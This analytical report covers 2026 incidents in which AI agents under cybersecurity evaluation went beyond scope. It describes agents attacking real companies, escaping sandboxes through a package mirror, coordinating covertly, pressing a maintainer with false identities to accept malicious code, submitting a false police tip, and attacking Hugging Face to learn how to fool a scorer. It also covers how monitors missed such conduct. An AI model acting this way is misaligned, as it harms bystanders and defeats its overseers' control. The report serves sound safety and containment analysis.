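During the incident, Mythos 5's reasoning clearly treated what it saw as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. So the model could recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while working on the task. The researchers then replayed the incident from the point where the model was settling on its plan to publish the package, but made the surroundings look more real. This raised the share of replays in which the model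 acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%.

That result seriously weakens the July explanation. If a mistaken belief had caused the conduct, correcting the belief should have changed the conduct. Telling the model bluntly that one machine was live on the public internet did stop it from using its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

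The research model's stop was also less impressive than it first seemed. When Anthropic replayed the moment the model recognised a real company, the model backed off within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have a 50% chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know how close that is to the truth, and the model might never stop if the chances aren't independent.

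Opus 4.7 differed in that it generally accepted that the company was real, answering "yes" 89% of the time when asked. It also treated access as permitted because the company was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. It took some action against the company's site in about 69% of unedited replays, and proof that the business had existed for years made no real difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was harmless reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. For this model, a sentence about scope might well have prevented the most damaging of the July incidents.

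Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to compare its models. In a capture-the-flag task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are hard to apply to real tests because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models misbehaved only while correctly treating at least part of the situation as fake. A second set of simulations is more informative because it used ordinary programming work, with no instruction to attack anything. Mythos 5 still tried to get past the sandbox in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

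One cause may be a choice Anthropic made during training. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises in respecting boundaries and one without. Its employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and the other seemed like it might be lazier, so Anthropic released the version without them. It now considers this a mistake. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but a version that received more of these exercises scored considerably better on a test for such reasoning.

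### Who answers for the model's conduct

Constantin contrasts four laboratories losing control of their models, which would be a story about capability, with one faulty test environment, which would be "a story about supplier management". The September findings make it hard to choose between the two. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But once the network was open, what happened next depended on the model, which no supplier could have fixed.

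The findings therefore give the developer a duty to warn its partners, but the builder is still responsible for containment. Irregular tests what a model will do when it has permission to attack, so it can't rely on the model to behave, and its environments have to contain even a badly behaved one. Only the developer can warn a partner about a model's known tendencies, and Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both problems in its published descriptions of earlier models. A partner that knew a model tended to explain away evidence that its environment was real would have had more reason to add a second barrier and less reason to trust a prompt.

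Both companies also made several smaller mistakes. Irregular chose the fictional name. In its prompt, Anthropic stated as fact something about Irregular's network that it had not checked. In the January incident, the command to abandon the task failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a sensible way to organise repairs but leaves unclear which ones a partner should make.

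By contrast, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini "acted appropriately", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). She said the model guessed credentials for sites it took to be part of the test and stopped in all three cases. Google called the incidents "mistaken identity". It had known about them since the end of July and judged that it didn't have to disclose them, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

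Google's explanation is close to the one Anthropic offered in July and withdrew a little over a week before Google's statement. Anthropic's replays show that a model's stated belief and a single decision to stop can both mislead. Google may still be right about Gemini, which is a different model and stopped three times rather than once. But its reasoning leaves a gap in disclosure, because if a developer need only report misalignment, and an open network counts as the partner's mistake, nobody has to report an intrusion of this kind.

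### What Anthropic now asks of outside partners

Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them under new terms. Its August post sets out practices for every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards against cyberattacks. The practices apply in full wherever the partner uses its own harness, sandbox or agents, and Anthropic says it follows them internally too. It doesn't specify who pays for any of them. Unless a contract provides otherwise, whoever does the work presumably pays for it, and the partner does most of the work.

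The partner must run each test in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only permitted outside connection is to the service through which the agent reaches the model, and the keys to that service stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic wants the configuration verified before every evaluation but doesn't say who should verify it, so the partner may end up checking its own work. The developer could easily check too, because its own model is inside the partner's sandbox. Before the test begins, it can have the model try to reach one harmless outside address and then read the result in the transcript. This check would have caught the open connection on the agent's own machine in the Opus 4.7 runs. Catching the indirect routes in other incidents would require the same attempt from every machine in the environment, which only the partner can readily make.

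Before the evaluation, the partner should run an **escape test**, in which the model studies the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to get out. People should watch closely, and the test should run without an internet connection, ideally inside a second sandbox. The partner both runs the test and judges the result. This is probably the most expensive item. Anthropic would like partners to do it "at length", which is difficult for a company whose customers expect the whole assessment within three days. A developer that wants a long escape test as well as the assessment will have to allow more time and probably pay for it.

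The partner must confirm that the challenge has a solution, since agents with an impossible task tend to look for answers elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't require anyone else to confirm this. The partner can either solve the task itself or pay for a model to do so, and can reuse the result until the task changes. This check would not have prevented the research model's incident or the January one, because in both the target was available at the start and disappeared during the run. To prevent those, the partner would need to keep checking that the target is up, and the agent would need a working way to give up. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. The practices don't include a working exit, although Anthropic has evidence that one helps and had a faulty one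 itself.

Every prompt must state the scope of the task, including the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It must phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. Whoever writes the prompt is responsible for this, and in the July incidents that was at least partly Anthropic. Either side can easily verify it by reading the prompt.

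Such an instruction may lose its effect as a run goes on. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, the model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder was three turns old. Without a reminder it never stopped. The whole run lasted almost 1,900 actions. A limit stated at the outset may work better than one that arrives mid-attack, because the agent hasn't yet committed to anything, and the Opus 4.7 replays are somewhat encouraging. Still, having the harness repeat the scope at intervals would be an easy precaution.

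The partner must run a monitor over the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the test. The monitor needs a definition of the test's scope, and if the agent goes outside that scope, the monitor must alert a person and end the run. The practices don't require anyone to test the monitor beforehand. The partner may have to run a second model alongside the first for a day or more, which could be expensive.

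A monitor's design also affects what it catches. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews runs after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers hid the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. With the research model, by contrast, the monitor would have caught the run only because the agent mentioned the harm in its reasoning. A partner that follows Anthropic's advice should therefore probably run the monitor both with and without the reasoning. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors, which act before a command runs, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. If Anthropic shared them, partners would not have to build their own.

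The list is weakest on outside verification. Anthropic has asked partners to commit to the practices, and in September it described them as requirements. In July it promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its suppliers. But it hasn't described an audit, a right to inspect a partner's network or any evidence that a partner must provide before a test. If nobody checked the commitments, Anthropic would be in roughly the same position as in January, when it believed a network was closed because that was the arrangement.

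In a letter to Meta published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), senators call misconfigurations with sandbox partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and argue for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

Irregular has disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual reviews and set up an internal team to challenge the company's assumptions about containment. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because somebody may register a matching domain after the first check. It has promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, and OpenAI has said it will take part.

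The white paper will cover standards for internet access. Irregular considers this access essential to some realistic tests because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic's practices allow it. If a test needs a connection, Anthropic will work with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its declared scope. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate set of incidents that August, from tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access.

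## Tests that were given internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used to deliberately connect its cybersecurity tests to the internet. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests tried to deceive and attack real people. The network was working as AISI intended, so checking its settings would not have revealed a fault.

### What AISI allowed and what it forbade

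UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent practises attacks. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, in virtual machines that kept the agents away from its other systems. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as trusted testers may do.

AISI gives two reasons for the internet access. Human attackers have the internet, so a model tested without it might look less dangerous than it is. The agents also had to download tools, but a package mirror might have been enough for that, since downloading tools requires much less access than imitating an attacker does.

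The prompts restricted what agents could do inside the range but not on the internet. In its technical report, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI called the access a "deliberate part" of the testing and acknowledged that nobody had told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. AISI explained that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

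Some of the restrictions inside the range were also wrong. In several runs, the instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so the task looked impossible without breaking a rule. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of its 10 runs with these instructions. Obeying is harder when the task looks impossible, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

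AISI counted 19 actions outside the test's limits across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test, and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it wrote that several attempts had come close to succeeding.

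No agent broke out of its sandbox, and AISI wrote that none had tried to. (XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic found six runs in which Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the password of "the evaluation computer". If that was the agent's own machine, the two accounts don't conflict.)

### How AISI noticed, and what it changed

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run within an hour. But the misconduct had begun on 25 July, so AISI took up to three days to notice it.

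The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor for the test itself. As with ROME's cryptocurrency mining, the agent happened to do something that security teams commonly look for.

Checking a few transcripts during the test would probably have exposed the problem sooner. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. The chance that five transcripts picked at random would include at least one of the nine is

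1 − (34 × 33 × 32 × 31 × 30) / (43 × 42 × 41 × 40 × 39)

or about 71%. Sampling works much better here than it would have in Irregular's tests, where intrusions were far rarer.

UK AISI reported the incident to GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties and began auditing its earlier tests for similar conduct. It is adding real-time monitors that can block an action, along with checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, and it already used such controls in all its other evaluations.

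AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open access for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Other testers could easily make the same mistake, since the risk can grow even when the test setup stays the same. Requiring a new decision about internet access for each new model would be a simple precaution.

### Why newer models behaved better

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of Mythos 5's conduct. Both found that it behaved worst of the models they compared and that newer Anthropic models behaved much better, but they disagree about why.

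*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, AISI, 2026) begins with replays of the worst run. On long tasks, the software periodically condenses an agent's work so far into a summary, and the agent continues from that. The team edited the summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let the model continue with simulated tools. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every replay, although it usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that this would harm a real person. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%). The explicit prohibition worked far better than the evidence alone, but that failure rate is still too high when the target is a bystander.

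The team then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at a security task and left the agent free to attack outside parties.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tools' results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
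| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

A model can have a low attack rate without showing restraint. When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement in its newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues aren't confident of this, because those models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs.

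Anthropic's September finding that extra alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning gives its explanation some experimental support. The finding shows that training can help, but biased reasoning is only one part of what went wrong in July, and a model might also recognise that the evaluation of biased reasoning is a test. Both explanations could be partly right, and no published result distinguishes between them, so AISI's caution seems justified. Comparing only the runs in which models voiced no suspicion of being tested would help, though a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

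### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic has also had trouble with internet access in its own work. On 9 October, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on its web-fetching tool.

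Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company called the real-world impact "minimal" and considered the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

In one of the cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

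The incident may well have done little damage, but the police still had reason to complain. A false tip can waste detectives' time or point them towards an innocent person, and for two months only Anthropic could tell them where this one came from.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since suspended live web access for its internal evaluations. This goes further than its August practices, which blocked internet access by default only for cybersecurity tests. But some of the October cases came from internal use rather than evaluations. Employees who use Claude for real work often need it to reach the web, so Anthropic can't solve the problem there by disconnecting it.

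### Do realistic tests need the internet?

Anthropic first responded to AISI's report by calling for a "broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The main disagreement is over whether such tests need the live internet.

The best argument for access is that developers and governments use these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. A test that withholds something real attackers have can make a model look safer than it is, and the public then gets that model with safeguards that are too weak. Irregular makes much the same argument, and the incidents give it some support. Anthropic concedes that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it found in agents on the live internet, and AISI saw agents try to manipulate real people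 for the first time when they were on the live internet.

The best argument against access is that outsiders never agreed to take part. AISI can accept a risk to its own computers, but not on behalf of a stranger who maintains free software. After the incident, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) stated that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected", a standard that unrestricted internet access can't meet.

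Internet access can also make a test less accurate. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had created. Later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, and a later agent's progress might have come partly from an earlier agent's work.

The argument against internet access is stronger for a test like AISI's, because the target was inside a simulated network and the intended solution didn't involve anyone outside it. AISI could have measured whether a model reached the target without letting it contact outsiders. Access is easier to justify when a test measures how well a model uses the web itself, such as by gathering scattered information about an organisation, because no copy of the web contains everything a real attacker might find.

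One compromise is to approve only certain addresses, which finer network controls like AISI's make possible. This works well for downloading tools, but some websites, such as GitHub, both supply software and let people post messages. A rule that approved all of GitHub would not have protected the maintainer. The operator would have to allow reading but not posting, or copy the necessary files in advance.

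Another option is to **use replicas**. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI did this when testing GPT-6 Astra before release. A language model simulated every website and machine, so nothing the agent did could reach a real person. The replicas reproduced the kind of attack seen in July, so they can reveal such behaviour once testers know to look for it.

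The drawback of a simulation is that models may notice it. In 89% of runs, Astra stated that its tools' results were fabricated. A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack more freely, and a model that suspects a test of its alignment may behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence anyway. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 also called its target simulated when it was real. Good behaviour in a replica should count as weaker evidence, especially if the model suspected a test.

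A third option is to **supervise live access**, which Anthropic does with outside partners whose tests need a connection. This keeps the test realistic, but a monitor that reacts after an action may be too late, since a message sent to a stranger can't be taken back. A safer version would hold every attempt to post, send or upload something until a person approved it. That would slow some tests badly, but such attempts should be rare in an exercise like AISI's, where the target is inside the range.

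### Who is responsible once the internet is open

Trying to connect from inside the sandbox is a useful check when a test is meant to be offline, but not when internet access is intentional. In that case, the tester has to tell the agent what it may do, monitor what it does, and answer to anyone outside the test whom it affects.

AISI had all of these duties in its own test. It wrote the prompts but included no limits on online conduct. It had the authority to stop the runs and did so quickly, but only after a general security alert. It did best at answering to outsiders. It told GitHub what had happened before publishing its report a week after the discovery.

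Anthropic had a smaller part in AISI's test. It supplied a model that could run without its filters, so it could have asked what limits and monitoring would replace them. Its August practices now require limits and monitoring from partners.

In the October cases, Anthropic had all the duties. Some limits existed, since Claude worked around them, but they didn't reliably make it stop. The two-month delay suggests that nobody was watching the run that produced the false tip, or that whoever was watching missed it. The delay also made it impossible to warn the police promptly.

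In the most serious AISI run, people with no part in the test did much to prevent harm. One outsider examined the agent's code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected the code. Neither could have known that it came from a government test. Testers who use the live internet could at least make themselves easy to find by sending all traffic from addresses registered in their own name, publishing a contact that someone answers at any hour, and blocking access to services that hide where traffic comes from. A maintainer or police department that noticed something odd could then reach the people able to stop the run.

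## OpenAI's test environment and the Hugging Face intrusion

In the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, the sandboxes had no direct internet access, whereas the network was left open by mistake in Irregular's tests and AISI opened it on purpose. When an agent tried to connect directly on 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agents got out through the package mirror, the one service the rules allowed them to use. OpenAI also had several chances to stop the work before the intrusion, including an alert two weeks earlier that its staff traced to the right test.

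OpenAI's technical report is the only detailed account of those chances. METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents did and why. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their agreement excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its remedies, and it let OpenAI remove non-public information from the published report.

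### One approved way out

OpenAI ran each agent in its own isolated container and controlled network access separately, so engineers could give an agent a computer with a command line, a browser and a package installer without connecting it to the internet. Some tasks ran with no internet or tools, while others allowed packages or limited browsing.

Outside material reached the closed network through two services. The package mirror, OpenAI's own copy of JFrog's Artifactory, supplied software, and WebCache supplied web content to some workloads under central rules. The ExploitGym test allowed only packages, and OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" in its first disclosure.

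The mirror weakened that isolation in two ways. An agent that gained control of it could use its internet connection. The mirror also served many containers at once, and many of them used the same credentials, so agents that could not contact one another directly could all read and write in the same place. In May, during training, an agent left a request for a missing file on the mirror. Other agents found the request and began leaving their own notes there. The credentials OpenAI had given them allowed this, so they did not need to exploit a software flaw.

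Trying to reach an outside address from inside a sandbox would have revealed the open network in Irregular's tests, but it would have revealed no problem in OpenAI's environment. A tester there would have had to check what the mirror itself could reach, and whether a harmless file left from one sandbox was visible from another.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had used a somewhat similar design for the benchmark. Their paper, *ExploitGym*, describes a proxy that blocked every outside address except a short list for installing packages and building software. The proxy was meant to reduce security risks and stop agents from searching the web for answers. Jingxuan He, a co-author, said in an interview that models had cheated on the benchmark before but had stayed inside the sandbox, according to The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026).

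That record doesn't prove the paper's design was safe. Most of its runs were stopped after two hours, whereas many of OpenAI's agents worked for days, and OpenAI's research model was trained to be unusually persistent. But a proxy that only filters addresses does much less than Artifactory, which also manages users, permissions and stored files, so it probably has fewer flaws.

### The decisions before the intrusion

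| Date | What OpenAI's staff had learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the mirror to exchange messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the mirror | Took the mirror offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
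| 7 July | A rebuilt mirror was running, with the known flaws blocked | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | There was odd activity in OpenAI's own systems, and stolen credentials matched Hugging Face's | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

Because of the delay after May, the research model that led the intrusion trained while both the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced the model. Rebuilding the mirror in July erased the agents' old messages, but the model kept whatever it had learned. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were leaving messages on the new mirror by a different method.

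The decision on 27 June to let an ExploitGym run continue is harder to defend. A monitoring tool had detected agents searching the research network for services they could reach, and responders traced this to the run and identified the message board. They apparently didn't know that agents had taken administrator control of the mirror the day before, but they knew that agents in a test of hacking skill were reaching systems outside their sandboxes. Stopping the run would have meant losing some time and computing power. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought it could continue, or who had the authority to overrule them. The agents kept control of the mirror for another eight days, until their traffic overloaded it and set off a second alert.

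Stopping the June run would have given OpenAI an extra week to study the agents' behavior before starting a larger test. It would not by itself have prevented the intrusion, because the agents later got out through a different flaw.

The responders also seem not to have passed on what they learned on 27 June. According to OpenAI, during the repairs of 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its importance. Whoever approved the restart may have thought the only problem was a software fault that OpenAI had repaired, when the model also looked for ways around its limits.

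Before the restart, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the mirror and restricted the requests agents could send to it. On 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed. About 35 hours later, another attempt succeeded. A few failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that a complicated service blocks every route out, especially when tens of thousands of agents will be trying next. OpenAI could have restarted with a few dozen agents and had someone monitor them.

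OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The appeal to hindsight is fair for the first odd notes in May, but it is generous to OpenAI for 27 June, when the responders already had the main facts.

### Nine days without knowing

Agents first ran commands on one of Hugging Face's production machines on 11 July, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several of its computing clusters. In all, they ran code on 41 machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% were copies of the research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

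At about 01:30 on 12 July, before anyone had acted against the attack, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI still didn't know about the intrusion on 19 July, when its monitoring tool detected strange requests inside its own systems. Agents running another of its models had taken over part of the research infrastructure there. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the requests were detected. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

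Hugging Face noticed the intrusion in about two days, from traces on its own machines. OpenAI took nine days, although it had the agents' commands and written reasoning. Forlini (2026) concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, and these detection times support her conclusion.

### Who held each control

| Failure | Who held the control | Who else could have limited the harm |
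|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws in Artifactory | JFrog | OpenAI, by keeping the mirror off the internet |
| A mirror that joined the sandboxes to one another and to the internet | OpenAI | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Tests that went on after the June alert | OpenAI | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Tasks with no known solution | ExploitGym's academic authors | OpenAI, by limiting how long agents worked on them |
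| An application that ran code for anyone | A customer of Modal | Modal, by closing outgoing traffic by default |
| Working credentials left in public | The users who owned them | Hugging Face, by finding and cancelling them |
| Datasets that could run code on production machines | Hugging Face | OpenAI, by containing its agents |

OpenAI appears in five of the seven rows. The others each controlled one step, and none of them knew that the test was running.

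JFrog's failure is the easiest to excuse. Between 26 June and 13 July, the agents used at least four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. JFrog writes in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU hours, which is more searching than most software ever faces. JFrog fixed the flaws. Cloud customers got the fix automatically, but customers who ran their own copies, as OpenAI did, had to install it.

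JFrog argues that speed of repair is now the most important factor in security, and writes that OpenAI had a "fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. It doesn't specify the event, but if it means the discovery on 5 July, agents were getting out through another flaw by the early hours of 8 July. The patches covered only the flaws that somebody had reported. No vendor can keep up with four new flaws in 18 days by patching them one at a time, so a mirror has to be placed where its failure does little harm. OpenAI could, for instance, have filled a mirror with packages in advance and then disconnected it from the internet, although agents would sometimes have needed a package that wasn't there.

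He called for developers to give "formal guarantees", meaning mathematical proof, that AI cannot exploit their software. Proving this would be a huge job for a product as large as Artifactory. It is much more realistic for a small program that only serves stored files, which is most of what a sandbox needs from a mirror.

JFrog also blames "an upload credential left behind" for the message board, but OpenAI describes the shared credentials as a deliberate part of the design. The second message board appeared even after OpenAI had removed them.

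### The tasks that nobody had solved

Each ExploitGym task gives the agent a known flaw in a real program and an input that triggers it. The agent has to develop this into a working attack and retrieve a flag. Some flaws can't be used that way. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that some failures may come from "non-exploitable vulnerabilities, where success is impossible". They also had no complete solution for every task, because writing one is extremely difficult. (They saw one advantage in this, since a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist.)

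OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. If the figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a solved one. This is strong evidence that the agents who turned to one another were mostly those who were stuck.

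It is weaker evidence about impossible tasks, because an unsolved task may still be solvable. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well over the 198 that went unsolved. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent can sometimes get the flag through another flaw. The benchmark's creators had a second model read each transcript to rule this out, but OpenAI did not use such a check. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's models must have solved at least 70 tasks without using the intended flaw.

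The 93% figure also can't separate the difficulty of a task from the time an agent spent on it. An agent with an easy task finishes and leaves, while one with a hard task keeps looking around, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. Being stuck also doesn't fully explain why agents joined. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board came from that group, nearly three quarters of the group never joined.

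Including only tasks with a proven solution would probably have helped, but it would have removed most of the benchmark. At publication in May, the models tested had together solved 239 tasks. Keeping only those would have meant dropping the other 659, about 460 of which OpenAI's models later answered in one way or another. A benchmark meant to find the limit of what models can do needs some tasks beyond the current limit.

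A more reasonable duty for the builder is to state for each task whether a solution is known. ExploitGym could have done this with little effort for some of the Linux tasks, which came from a competition that supplies working attacks. The paper does give a general warning, which OpenAI could hardly have missed because two of its employees co-wrote the paper.

OpenAI decided how to use such a task. It gave some agents far more time to reason than its public products allow, and it gave them no good way to stop. In the benchmark paper's runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often concluded early on that a flaw was not exploitable and ended the attempt. The benchmark scored this as a failure, even where the model may have been right. Testers can't always tell whether a task is impossible, but they can let an agent give that answer without penalty.

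OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. The agents had also read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a second model would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. No such scorer was in use, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

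Wijk and colleagues' account is probably the better one on this point, because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts in which the agents discuss their reasons at length. But there was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them about an incident it had taken part in.

If they are right, keeping the solutions more secret would not have protected Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined it anyway, although an early account by Fortune (2026) had suggested that the agents may not have considered it cheating.

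### Modal's answer

On 9 July, agents found an application on Modal that ran code sent by anyone. A Modal customer had set it up for CyberGym, an older benchmark from the same group at UC Berkeley. The agents used the application as a base for reaching Hugging Face. Nobody has publicly identified the customer. Modal declined to comment on the CyberGym connection, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In an interview, He said that many copies of CyberGym exist and that he didn't know who had set up this one, but that whoever did had clearly not secured it.

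Modal replied that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". The customer had put the application on a public address without a login, and the agents' code had stayed inside that customer's own container. Duties in the cloud industry are usually divided this way, with the provider securing the platform and the customer securing the applications it runs there.

As an account of how the agents got in, the reply is correct. OpenAI's findings agree with it, and no other customer suffered.

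The reply is less convincing about what happened next. The container was useful to the agents because they could send traffic out of it, which Modal allows by default. A program that compiles and tests code probably needs few outside connections, perhaps none. If Modal had blocked outbound connections by default, the customer's mistake would have let strangers use some free computing power but not attack a third company from the container.

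A closed default at Modal would have removed a convenient tool and possibly slowed the agents down, but they might still have managed without it. They had reached the internet the day before, and they also passed traffic through other public services, such as one that takes screenshots of web pages.

Modal's reply also doesn't address detection. The agents were using the container by 9 July, and on 13 July Hugging Face had to contact Modal to get them locked out. Modal offers its customers monitoring tools, but a customer who doesn't require a login at a public address is unlikely to be watching its traffic. Dividing responsibility only between Modal and its customer leaves neither responsible for detecting misuse that harms an outsider such as Hugging Face.

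### Exposed credentials and Hugging Face's own weaknesses

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on the company's site. The people who had published them, presumably by accident, were responsible for keeping them secret. But Hugging Face was better placed to solve the problem, since it can recognise its own credentials in a public file and cancel them. OpenAI also had a warning in its own records, because agents doing other work had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May.

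The credentials gave access only to ordinary user accounts. The agents got further because Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets users upload, and two weaknesses in that process let a specially made dataset run code on a production machine. The agents could collect credentials for much of the rest of the production system from one such machine, so a single failure exposed far too much, as a firewall failure had at Capital One in 2019.

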